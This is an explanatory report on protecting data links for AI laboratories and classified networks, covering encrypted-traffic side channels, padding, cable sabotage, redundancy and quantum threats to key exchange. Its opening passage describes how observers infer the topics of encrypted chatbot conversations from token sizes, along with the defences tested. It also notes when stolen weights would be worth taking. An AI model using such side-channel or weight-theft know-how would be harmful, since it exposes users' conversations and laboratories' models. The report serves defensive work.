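A real observer would have to find a few relevant conversations among a great many others. McDonald and Bar Or projected that for 17 models, an attacker could find 5 to 20% of the targets with no false alarms when there was one target per 10,000 unrelated conversations. They acknowledge that this projection needs caution. A classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an observer who found a fifth of the targets would get roughly 13 false alarms for each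 target found. The experiment clearly shows that encrypted traffic can reveal a conversation's topic, but it is too small to show that mass surveillance would work this well.

Each of the three defences they tried lowered the scores by only a few points in their main comparison:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
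| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The defences worked unusually poorly for the models in this table. For most of the others tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Adding fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random text to their streamed answers. McDonald and Bar Or judged that this probably makes the attack impractical with current methods.

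### Many users in one tunnel

These experiments mostly gave the observer one activity at a time. A tunnel between two offices may carry thousands of conversations and downloads at once, and the outer packets don't show which belongs to whom.

A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose that each of *N* other users adds random variation of typical size σ to the traffic in a given second. If they act independently, their combined variation is about σ√*N*, so one person's burst of size *b* stands out by a ratio of

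*b* / (σ√*N*).

The same burst is 100 times harder to see among 10,000 other users than with only one. Other users' traffic hides a short question to a language model far better than a large file transfer, which can exceed all of that traffic combined. This protection also disappears when only one researcher is working, such as late at night.

Experiments with overlapping web pages also suggest that mixed traffic is harder to identify. In 2014 Marc Juarez and colleagues tested website recognition on Tor and found that accuracy fell from nearly 80% to about 10% when a user opened a second page within a few seconds of the first. Researchers have since used neural networks to recover much of that accuracy, though only with a handful of overlapping pages. These results don't cover a busy tunnel between two sites, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that mixed traffic will hide its users or that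 the figures for single users will apply.

### What training traffic might reveal

There is little public evidence on frontier training. The closest recent experiments concern federated learning, in which separate devices train copies of a model on their own data and send updates to a central server. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an observer who uses the sizes, directions and timing of encrypted updates to identify the general type of neural network. The observer also tries to tell whether the training data is text, audio or video. *FLARE* (2025) applies a similar method to wireless traffic.

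*FLINT* (2026) infers the type of network from 5G radio signals, without access to individual packets. It also reports that coarse statistics about communication weren't enough to separate modern model families, so the observer needs finer detail.

These papers contain little about what a frontier laboratory's traffic would reveal. Rivals can already guess that its model is some kind of transformer, the design behind most language models. They would want to know the model's size, how the laboratory divides the work among its chips, and how far the training run has got. An outside observer sees only the traffic between sites, and most of the traffic that would reveal this division of work stays inside the building.

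Suppose two sites each train a copy of a model and exchange updates every 30 minutes. An observer sees about 500 gigabytes go each way every time. If each update contains one number for every parameter, the number of parameters is

*N* = *V* / *b*,

where *V* is the volume in bytes and *b* is the number of bytes per parameter. Two bytes would mean a model with 250 billion parameters, and half a byte would mean one trillion. The estimate would be too low if the sites exchange only the most important changes. Volume alone therefore gives a rival a rough guess, which the laboratory can easily make worse.

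The timing of the traffic is harder to disguise. Regular exchanges show that a training run is under way, and a gap of several hours suggests a failure. If the exchanges stop after three months and one large transfer follows, the run has probably finished and a copy of the model may be moving to another site. A rival could use this to predict a release, and a thief would know when the weights were worth stealing. Neither would learn anything about the training method from the packets. These disclosures may matter little to a company that announces its data centres and models, but a secret government project might consider the existence of the link sensitive.

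### Sending at a constant rate

A site can hide the volume and timing of its traffic by sending packets of the same size at a fixed rate all day. The encryptor fills them with real data when it has any and padding otherwise. An observer then sees the same stream whether the site is training a model or closed.

Older IPsec padding puts only one original packet in each outer packet, so a 64-byte piece of a phone call might occupy 1,500 bytes. Hopps's method packs several small packets together and splits large ones across several outer packets. With typical IPsec settings, it fits about 22 of those 64-byte packets in the space the older method uses for one. A laboratory can test this without special hardware by using strongSwan, an open-source IPsec program that documents the method in *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*.

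The amount of filler depends on how far the link's capacity exceeds its average use. A 10-gigabit-per-second link that carries 1 gigabit of real data per second also sends 9 gigabits of filler. The laboratory could choose a lower constant rate, but large transfers would then take longer. The table's figures exclude packet headers and assume that nothing else is waiting when the model is sent.

| Constant rate | Filler for each part of content | Filler in 30 days | Time to send a 2-terabyte model |
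|---|---|---|---|
| 2 gigabits per second | 1 | 0.3 petabytes | 2.2 hours |
| 5 gigabits per second | 4 | 1.3 petabytes | 53 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 9 | 2.9 petabytes | 27 minutes |

If the laboratory rents a dedicated line for a fixed price, the filler costs almost nothing. It also doesn't delay real data, since the encryptor pads only when no data is waiting. A customer who pays by volume would pay ten times as much on the 10-gigabit link. On a shared satellite link, the filler would take capacity from other users.

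Constant-rate sending suits the draft SL5 design particularly well at the boundary of a Weight Enclave. If the laboratory has already capped outgoing data at 1 megabit per second, keeping that channel full all the time takes very few extra resources.

Hopps's standard allows a strictly constant rate only where the user controls the whole path, because a sender that ignores congestion can harm other people's traffic. Across the public internet, the encryptor has to slow down when the network is crowded and speed up again afterwards. An observer can see these changes, but they reveal nothing about the contents as long as other people cause the congestion. If the laboratory's own unpadded traffic shares the line and rises whenever a training run ends, the padded tunnel will slow down at that moment and reveal that the run has ended, so the laboratory needs to put the two on separate lines.

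Padding also stops malicious software from signalling through packet sizes or timing, as long as the encryptor keeps to its schedule. It doesn't hide the two encryptors' addresses or the link's capacity. An upgrade from 10 to 100 gigabits per second would still suggest that the laboratory was planning something larger. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to install and run the extra capacity long before a project begins.

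### What an isolated site still shows

An air-gapped site has no outside line to watch, but its electricity use can still reveal its size and activity. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs 1.5 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 67,000 chips. During training, thousands of chips can start and stop together, which Meta reported in 2024 could change a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Someone with detailed measurements from the local grid might therefore be able to follow a training run without seeing any packets. Batteries can smooth these changes, but they can't hide the site's total consumption.

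Satellite photographs show new buildings and cooling equipment, and planning documents may describe the power supply. Server deliveries show when the site is expanding. Couriers who carry drives in and out also create a pattern. If a van that normally comes once a week arrives three times in one day, something has probably changed.

A laboratory that connects several sites over encrypted links also reveals most of this. An air gap removes only the information an observer could get from the traffic, and a properly padded link could remove nearly as much. Traffic analysis alone is therefore a weak reason to choose an air gap, unless the laboratory needs to hide that the connection exists.

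### Measuring a padded link

A laboratory could test whether its padding hides activity by having a computer randomly choose, every ten minutes, whether the red side stays idle or exchanges training updates. Analysts would record traffic on the black side with precise timestamps and try to identify which periods were idle. They would first receive some labelled examples, since a patient opponent could collect them over time.

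If the padding works, the analysts should do no better than guessing. After 1,000 new trials, 500 correct answers would put their true success rate between about 47% and 53% with 95% confidence. If they got 600 right, the link would be leaking information. The laboratory should repeat the test during heavy load, key changes, packet loss and restarts, when an encryptor is most likely to miss its schedule. It should also compare a dedicated line with a route across the internet.

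In a second trial, a cooperative program on the red side would try to signal to the analysts, who would measure how many bits per second got through. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes.

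## What happens when the shared link fails or is cut?

An opponent who can record traffic on a carrier's line can often stop it too. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because encrypted packets still have to cross the line. The crudest method is to cut the cable, but an opponent who controls a router can drop or delay only some packets.

Even small losses can slow a link badly. Most file transfers use TCP, the internet's usual method of reliable delivery, which treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. In 1997 Matthew Mathis and colleagues published a rough formula for the speed of one connection:

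speed ≈ 1.22 *S* / (*R*√*q*),

where *S* is the amount of data in each packet, *R* is the time for a round trip and *q* is the fraction of packets lost. With 1,400-byte packets, a 60-millisecond round trip and a loss of 1%, the connection manages about 2.3 megabits per second, even on a 10-gigabit line. Newer versions of TCP cope better. The link's owners might take the attack for a poor line, since every packet that arrived would still carry a valid authentication tag.

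An attacker can also flood the link with junk. The encryptor will reject each packet, but the junk will already have used up the line's capacity. Floods can be accidental too. On 13 November 2026, excess data overwhelmed old equipment at the US Federal Aviation Administration and halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, according to International Business Times UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026). The agency had just installed a new router at one of the two sites it suspected were involved.

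### Encryptors that fail closed

An encryptor on a classified boundary has to fail closed (stop traffic when something goes wrong) rather than fail open (let it through). It stops traffic if the outputs of its encryption engines don't match or if it has no valid key, so a missed key change or an expired certificate can cut off a base as completely as a broken cable.

IPsec encryptors agree on new keys using packets that look different from the ones that carry data, so an attacker who controls a router on the link can drop only the key-agreement packets. The tunnel works normally until the current key expires, then stops. Operators can start each key change early, which gives them time to react if it fails. They could also let the old key run longer, but anyone who stole it could then read more traffic.

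### Damage in the Baltic and Red Seas

Undersea cables suffer 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from fishing gear, anchors and other accidents, according to Nikolich and Gallo's *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (2026). Dragged anchors alone cause about 30% of faults, according to an industry official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Fears of cable cuts in Red Sea, internet disruptions rise*. A cut near a suspicious ship is therefore weak evidence of sabotage.

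| Incident | Damage | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Red Sea, February 2024 | Three telecoms cables | The anchor of a ship adrift after a Houthi missile strike |
| Baltic, November 2024 | Two telecoms cables | Suspicion fell on the *Yi Peng 3*; a Swedish inquiry found no conclusive evidence |
| Baltic, December 2024 | One power and four telecoms cables | The *Eagle S* dragged its anchor; the criminal case is unresolved |
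| Baltic, January 2025 | One telecoms cable | A Swedish prosecutor ruled it an accident |
| Red Sea, September 2025 | Four telecoms cables | Probably a dragged anchor, but unproven |
| Baltic, December 2025 | Two telecoms cables | A court found that two of the *Fitburg*'s crew acted intentionally |

Malay Mail's *Baltic Sea cable sabotage timeline* (2026) covers the earlier Baltic cases. The *Fitburg* case has the strongest evidence of sabotage. According to PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage*, the Helsinki District Court found that the anchor's lock worked and that the crew had raised the anchor before leaving St Petersburg, then lowered it before the ship left Russian waters. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reports that the captain intends to appeal, so the finding could change. The finding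 also concerns two sailors and doesn't establish that a government gave them orders.

The *Eagle S* is harder to classify. In August 2026 an appeals court accepted that the anchor may have dropped by accident, according to The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. But the crew then falsely told the authorities that both anchors were up, and dragged one for another 90 kilometres. The court sent the case back for trial. Before the *Fitburg* verdict, officials from several European countries had told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident the Baltic incidents were accidents.

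The Baltic telecoms cuts had little effect because the region has enough other cables to carry the traffic. Elisa and Arelion each own one of the two cables the *Fitburg* damaged. Elisa said its service continued as normal, and Arelion said the vast majority of its customers noticed nothing, according to Japan Today's *Authorities investigating damage to undersea telecom cable in Gulf of Finland*. Arelion had three cables fully severed within four days and expected to repair them all within two weeks, according to gCaptain's *Latvia Finds No Link Between Ship and Baltic Cable Breach* (2026).

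Where alternatives are scarce, one cut can do much more harm. In 2026, damage to a single cable between Syria and Egypt severely disrupted internet service across Syria, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*. Syria's state operator called it sabotage, but its claim is the only evidence of that. The Red Sea cuts of September 2025 caused moderate disruption, slowing connections in several countries, including India and Pakistan.

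Repairs can take far longer in a conflict. Fighting delayed repairs for months on the cables cut in 2024, and TechCentral's *The lessons Seacom learnt from its massive 2024 outage* describes how operators sent traffic around West Africa instead. Nikolich and Gallo count only about 22 repair ships in the world. They point out that one of the three companies that maintain cables in much of the Pacific is majority Chinese-owned, so China could prolong an outage there by refusing to send its ships.

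### Outages on military networks

A loss of commercial bandwidth probably disrupted American drone operations in Iraq in late 2008. The Australian Naval Institute's *Tumult in the deep* says flights from Balad air base fell from hundreds a day to tens because crews couldn't send video back to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Several undersea cables serving the Middle East failed that December, according to the blog post *Another Cluster of Cable Cuts* (2008), which cites a report of seismic activity near Malta shortly beforehand. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cable failures were connected to the drop in flights.

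Most known failures of classified networks began with the owners' equipment or maintenance. On 9 September 2016, the SIPRNet system at Creech Air Force Base failed. According to a contract notice quoted by Pawlyk (2016) in *Air Force Investigating Classified Network Outage at Creech*, staff had partly restored critical services with several less powerful devices, and the base had "no other backup system" if those failed. Drone flights continued because they didn't depend on SIPRNet.

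In December 2020 the Pentagon shut down SIPRNet for several hours during a working day to install emergency updates, according to three unnamed officials cited in Just the News' *Pentagon imposed emergency shutdown of computer network handling classified material* (2020). The NSA's internal classified network, NSANet, went offline on 17 November 2026 during what the agency called routine maintenance (WFTV, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). The agency didn't say how long the outage lasted.

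Public details of JWICS outages are even scarcer. Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the agency that runs it, has mentioned past "networking problems" without identifying any. These few cases show that a private cable wouldn't prevent every outage, but they can't show how often carriers' lines fail compared with government equipment, because the government doesn't have to publicise either kind of failure.

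### Alternate routes

By October 2024 Cossa's agency had almost finished replacing old JWICS equipment and adding the backup routes he had planned in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA ‘almost done’ with JWICS tech refresh goal to enhance network resiliency*. He also wanted software that would spot faults before they caused an outage. MeriTalk reports that the agency aimed to remove "single points of failure" and to isolate parts of the network that behaved abnormally.

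The Pentagon's shared backbone is getting a similar upgrade, software-defined networking, in which a central program monitors the available lines and selects which ones each site's equipment uses. Stanton told senators in March 2026 that DISA had completed the improvements at key sites and would test the design in exercises that year, including one called Olympus Fires. He gave no figures for how quickly traffic recovers. The design also adds a risk, because a bad instruction from the central program could disrupt several lines at once.

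Rerouting usually doesn't disturb the encryption. If the two encryptors keep the same outer addresses, their packets can take a different path through the same tunnel. But the remaining lines need enough spare capacity for the rerouted traffic. If three 10-gigabit-per-second lines each carry 7 gigabits per second and one fails, the other two can carry only 20 of the 21 gigabits per second.

### The arithmetic of backup links

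A link that works 99.5% of the time is down for 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 44 hours a year. If two such links fail independently, they are both down for

0.005² × 8,760 = 0.22 hours,

or about 13 minutes a year.

A second cable in the same trench adds little protection against digging, because one scoop can cut both. Cables at sea can share a risk even when they are many kilometres apart. The *Fitburg*'s anchor, for example, crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline. The formula used earlier for two encryption layers gives 4.6 hours a year with both links down if they share 10% of their failures, and 22 hours if they share half.

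The yearly average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A link with 99.5% availability might fail for 50 minutes every week or for two weeks every eight years. A laboratory could easily work around the weekly failures but might need couriers during the two-week one.

Encryptors also cause outages. If a site runs two in series and each is available 99.9% of the time, both are up 0.999² ≈ 99.8% of the time, which adds about 17 hours of outage a year. The site at the other end needs its own pair, so encryptors take the full path down for about 35 hours a year.

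| Connection between two sites | Time down per year |
|---|---|
| One link, two encryptors at each end | 79 hours |
| Two independent links sharing those encryptors | 35 hours |
| Two complete paths, each with its own link and encryptors | 42 minutes |

A laboratory that buys a second line but shares one set of encryptors between the lines therefore still has more than a day of outages each year. Duplicating the encryptors prevents most of these outages but doubles the number of devices to key, update and monitor. Putting more encryptors in series increases outages, and adding a third at each end of a single path would add about 17 hours a year. The draft SL5 standard leaves open whether several encryptors in series can protect a long link from a state.

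These figures assume that failures happen at random. Two links protect well against accidents but much less well against an attacker who knows where both run and can wait until one is under repair before cutting the other. In the spring of 2026, according to Nikolich and Gallo, Russian submersibles rehearsed disabling both cables that connect the Norwegian islands of Svalbard to the mainland.

### Who can wait for a repair

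A military command that loses its link may have only minutes to respond. The DoD Inspector General describes SIPRNet as supporting classified "war-fighting and planning applications", so a headquarters that is cut off may miss a changed order or keep working from an old plan. It needs a second way to communicate, such as satellite or radio, with the encryption keys already loaded. Local copies of plans also help, although each copy is another document to guard.

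A training run inside one building can continue without any outside link. In the draft SL5 design, researchers in a distant office would lose contact with the data centre if the link failed, but the run would continue. If a fault then stopped the run, staff on site would have to fix it without the researchers' help.

When the connection fails, a run spread over several sites has to stall or let each site continue separately. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, and all of them sit idle during each outage. Over 90 days, a single path with one link and two encryptors at each end would be down for about 19 hours, costing $3.9 million. Two complete paths would be down together for about ten minutes, costing roughly $35,000, so the second path could pay for itself in one run.

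If the sites keep training separately, they avoid waiting for the link, but their copies of the model diverge. When the link returns, the laboratory has to combine the copies or discard some of the work. How much it loses depends on how long the outage lasts and how often the sites normally exchange data.

Concentrating everything at one site also means that a single disaster could destroy it all. If each site has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed by a fire, an attack or another disaster, a single-site laboratory has a 1% chance of losing everything. With two independent sites, the chance of losing both falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least one rises to almost 2%. The laboratory can limit the damage by sending an encrypted copy of the weights to a second location every week. It would then lose at most about a week's training, though the copy would give thieves another target.

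An air-gapped site still depends on the power grid. Estlink 2, the power cable between Finland and Estonia that the *Eagle S* damaged, was out of service for about six months. Generators can keep a data centre's storage and cooling running, but powering every training chip for weeks would take as much equipment and fuel as a power station.

### Pulling the plug on purpose

A laboratory cannot confirm the 13-minute figure by waiting for outages, because if each outage lasts 12 hours, two independent links will be down together only about once every 27 years, for about six hours. It should instead look for causes that could take down both links. It can ask both carriers for maps of their routes, including the last few hundred metres into each building, and check them again every year, because carriers move traffic between cables.

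It should then disconnect parts of the system during its busiest hours, without warning the operators. Separate trials would remove a line, an encryptor, and the program that controls routing. Staff would record how long each recovery took, how much traffic the remaining equipment could carry, and whether any packet left unencrypted. DISA could publish the same measurements from Olympus Fires without revealing where its cables run.

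For a multi-site run, engineers could train two identical small models and cut one model's link at random times. Comparing the results would show how much extra training is needed to make up for an hour's outage. If it's only a little, the laboratory can save money on backup lines, and if it's a lot, the laboratory has a reason to keep the run in one building.

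## Will traffic recorded today stay unreadable?

An opponent who can't decrypt a link today can store its packets and wait for a better attack. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Replacing a weak encryptor doesn't protect the traffic an opponent has already stored.

Anyone with access to a shared line, such as the hackers who broke into carriers' routers, can make these copies. A 10-gigabit-per-second link that runs full all year carries about 39 petabytes, which would cost roughly $400,000 to store at $10 per terabyte. A laboratory that pads its link to a constant rate forces the opponent to store the filler too, but $400,000 wouldn't deter a major intelligence service.

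### What a quantum computer could break

The opponent has to record the exchange in which two encryptors agree on a key, as well as the data that follows. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, one device keeps a number *a* secret and sends *A* = *g*^*a* mod *p*. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to recover *a*. His method uses the function

*f*(*x*, *y*) = *g*^*x* · *A*^*y* mod *p*.

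Because *A* = *g*^*a*, adding *a* to *x* and subtracting 1 from *y* leaves the result unchanged, so the function repeats in a pattern that depends on *a*. To find the pattern, an ordinary computer would have to calculate too many values to be practical. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, so it can apply *f* to a combination of many inputs in one run. Interference then cancels most of the possible outcomes, and a few measurements are enough to calculate *a*.

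Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve key exchange and RSA. To factor 15, for example, the method can use the powers of 7. Their remainders after division by 15 repeat in a cycle of four numbers, 7, 4, 13 and 1. Half the cycle is two steps, so 7 is raised to the power of 2, giving 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50, and their greatest common divisors with 15 are its factors, 3 and 5.

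Nobody knows of a similar pattern in AES. The best general quantum attack on a shared key, Grover's algorithm, reduces a search of 2²⁵⁶ keys to about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 10²² years. A million machines would make the search only about a thousand times faster. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) therefore treats shared-key methods as secure if the key is long enough, and requires 256-bit keys at every classification level.

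### Keys that never cross the line

Even with AES-256, how long a tunnel's recorded traffic stays secret can depend heavily on how the encryptors got their key. If they negotiated it by Diffie–Hellman or elliptic curves, a future quantum computer could work it out from the recording. If staff loaded a random 256-bit key into both devices beforehand, as HAIPE allows, the recording contains no key exchange to attack.

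The pre-placed key also has to reach the encryptors safely. If a management system sent it over a line encrypted with RSA, an opponent who recorded the delivery could later recover the key with a quantum computer. A thief who copies the key doesn't need a quantum computer. Pre-placed keys used directly lack forward secrecy, so the thief could decrypt any traffic already recorded under that key.

Encryptors can combine both methods by calculating the traffic key from a fresh Diffie–Hellman result and a pre-placed secret. An opponent then has to both steal the secret and break the exchange. The IETF standardised this for IPsec in RFC 8784. Administrators have to enable that feature, because an ordinary pre-shared key may be used only to prove identity, as it was on some of Juniper's firewalls.

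NSA allows pre-shared keys in some CSfC systems and prefers their standards-compliant use to unvalidated post-quantum algorithms. It warns that managing the keys is complex enough to limit the method to specialised uses. A laboratory with two or three sites would have few keys to manage. With two layers of encryption, a pre-shared key that stayed secret in either layer would protect the contents.

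Without such a secret, the second layer adds little protection against a quantum computer. The opponent would break the outer key exchange, which would expose the recorded inner exchange, and then break that too. Doing both takes roughly twice the work of breaking one.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has started its transition early enough. There is a problem if

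*x* + *y* > *z*,

where *x* is how many years the information must stay secret, *y* is how many years the organisation needs to change its encryption, and *z* is how many years remain until someone has a capable quantum computer.

If a secret must last 25 years (*x*) and the migration takes eight (*y*), *x* + *y* is 33 years. Counting from the end of 2026, the organisation is safe only if no capable machine exists before the end of 2059, because the traffic it sends just before finishing the migration in late 2034 must stay secret for another 25 years.

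Now suppose a machine appears in 2041. Anything sent since 2016 would still be sensitive, so about ten years of traffic could no longer be protected if someone had already recorded it. Finishing the migration in three years instead of eight would protect five more years of traffic.

The inequality is a planning rule rather than a prediction. It assumes that a secret keeps its full value until the day it expires, which is rarely true. An opponent might also keep its first capable machine secret, and outsiders would then learn *z* too late.

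### How large the machine would have to be

A quantum computer's physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one more reliable logical qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, though the computation would take longer, at just under a week. Both papers make the same assumptions about the hardware, including one error per thousand operations.

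He saved qubits partly by accepting a longer calculation. The 2019 formulas give about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations on three qubits. The 2025 design needs only 1,399 logical qubits but 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. Logical qubits fell by a factor of more than four, while physical qubits fell by a factor of about 20, so much of the remaining reduction must have come from error correction that needs fewer physical qubits.

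Longer RSA keys wouldn't help much. In Gidney's figures, breaking a 4096-bit key requires about twice as many logical qubits and six times as many Toffoli gates as breaking a 2048-bit key.

Estimates fell again in 2026. Babbush and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, calculated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. They withheld the circuits but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm the circuits' claimed properties without seeing them. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), in June an independent group openly published a design that needs similar resources for the main step.

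The elliptic-curve figure is more relevant to recorded tunnels than the RSA figures, because modern tunnels mostly use RSA to prove identity, while many use elliptic curves to agree on keys. In the earlier example of a 2-terabyte model sent under 40 keys, the opponent would have to break 40 key exchanges. One machine would need about nine months at a week per exchange, or less than seven hours at ten minutes per exchange.

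Some designs need far fewer qubits but require hardware that is harder to build. Babbush and colleagues note that the Pinnacle design for breaking RSA needs each qubit to connect to ten others, compared with four in ordinary chip designs. They add that nobody has simulated its error correction extensively. They consider their own half-million-qubit design more feasible, though several of them work at Google, which builds chips of that general kind. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses qubits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists a Caltech design that uses movable atoms.

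| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

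### When such a machine might exist

These papers estimate how large a machine would have to be, but not when anyone will build it. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the hardware available in June had roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the best demonstrations of logical qubits had reached 96. The gap is larger than these counts suggest, because breaking an elliptic-curve key also requires completing 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates with almost no errors. In 2025, Caltech physicists reported holding about 6,100 atoms in one array, but they hadn't run a large calculation on them.

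Turning an estimate into a forecast requires assuming a growth rate. If the number of qubits in the largest machines doubles every year from 1,180, it will reach 10,000 around 2029 and 500,000 around 2035. If it doubles every two years, the dates become 2032 and 2044. This calculation leaves out qubit quality, which may matter more than the number. It also leaves out differences between types of machine, since one type can't simply run a design made for another.

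None of these dates is late enough to protect information that must stay secret for 25 years, so people who disagree about how fast quantum computing will advance can still agree on what to do with most classified traffic. The timing matters much more for information that must stay secret for only a few years.

NSA doesn't claim to know when a capable quantum computer will exist, and notes that expert assessments "disagree significantly about timing". Companies' target dates aren't forecasts either. Google's goal of finishing its own migration in 2029 reflects how much risk it will accept.

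### Attacks that need no quantum computer

Advances in mathematics could also let ordinary computers break older public-key methods, and AI systems have begun to contribute to this research. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, had made these old keys easier to attack. Keys of 2048 bits and longer remained secure.

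On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. According to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, the agency said AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. Details of the discoveries are not public. The NSA and two other federal bodies stated that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

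After a briefing, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports that Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told people not to panic, because nothing public showed that 256-bit curves were broken. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* reports that another cryptographer, Filippo Valsorda, read the advisory as a possible reason to abandon those curves quickly. He based this reading on indirect wording rather than a confirmed attack.

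Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, quotes the advisory's advice for systems that can't yet use post-quantum settings, which is to "configure to the strongest approved classical options" from the NSA's older list. That list uses 384-bit curves and at least 3072-bit RSA, which is a small clue that the discovery concerns 256-bit curves. If it does, recordings of ordinary commercial VPN traffic may be at risk much sooner than recordings of classified tunnels that followed the NSA's rules. In Mosca's inequality, *z* should therefore be the time until any practical attack, with or without a quantum computer.

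### Is anyone actually harvesting?

American officials describe the threat with different degrees of certainty. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, refers to "the risk of adversaries collecting United States information now". The NSA says adversaries are already doing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The agency hasn't published a case that outsiders could check.

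The Chinese state-backed intrusions into telecom carriers show that a state can copy passing traffic, but not that anyone has stored encrypted packets to decrypt with a future quantum computer. Evidence of such storage would be hard to find, because any stored copies would be in the opponent's buildings and look like any other data.

Past behaviour still makes harvesting likely. In 1943 the US Army began studying Soviet telegrams it had collected but couldn't read. Because the Soviets had used some of their one-time keys twice, American codebreakers were able to decrypt wartime messages, and they continued until 1980 in a project called Venona. NSA rules that leaked in 2013 let the agency keep encrypted messages for as long as they might be useful in codebreaking. A laboratory has good reason to assume that a rival intelligence service also stores encrypted traffic, at least from the few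 lines the service considers most valuable.

### The new algorithms

The NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) sets the encryption methods for commercial equipment in national security systems. A tunnel mainly needs three of them. ML-KEM-1024 replaces Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves for agreeing on keys, ML-DSA-87 replaces older signatures for proving identity, and AES-256 continues to encrypt the traffic.

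In ML-KEM, one encryptor creates a public grid of numbers **A**, a secret list of small numbers **s** and a list of small random errors **e**. It publishes **A** and

**b** = **As** + **e**,

with all results reduced modulo 3329. The other encryptor uses **A** and **b** to lock up a random 256-bit value that only the holder of **s** can recover, and both devices derive their traffic keys from it. Without the errors, anyone could find **s** with ordinary algebra. With them, nobody knows a practical method, even for a quantum computer. The problem is equivalent to a search in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

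An ML-KEM-1024 public key is 1,568 bytes, so it doesn't fit in a standard 1,500-byte packet. NSA expects IPsec encryptors to run a small exchange with an older method first, then send the ML-KEM exchange inside the encrypted connection. The traffic key depends on both exchanges, so an opponent has to break both to read the traffic.

Cryptographers disagree about whether to build this kind of hybrid deliberately. NSA trusts its chosen algorithms and argues that combining methods makes software more complex, and that products fail more often because of coding and configuration errors than because of broken algorithms. The case for hybrids grew stronger on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by its unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

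The attack poses no practical danger in its current form. It beats older methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), outside reviewers estimated that breaking real keys this way would take at least a 302-digit number of operations. But the reviewers expect others to improve the attack. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that they recommended continuing the transition and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

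IPsec users will get a partial hybrid of ML-KEM and the older key exchange anyway, because of the packet-size problem. It would protect them if someone broke ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, but not if someone broke it with a quantum computer, which could break the older exchange too. Adding a pre-placed secret would cover that case.

### Deadlines and progress

CNSS set the dates for national security systems, and the June executive order covers the most important systems in the rest of the federal government.

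| Date | National security systems | Other high-value and high-impact federal systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must support CNSA 2.0 | |
| 31 December 2030 | Owners must have removed equipment that can't support it | Post-quantum key agreement required |
| 31 December 2031 | CNSA 2.0 required | Post-quantum signatures required |

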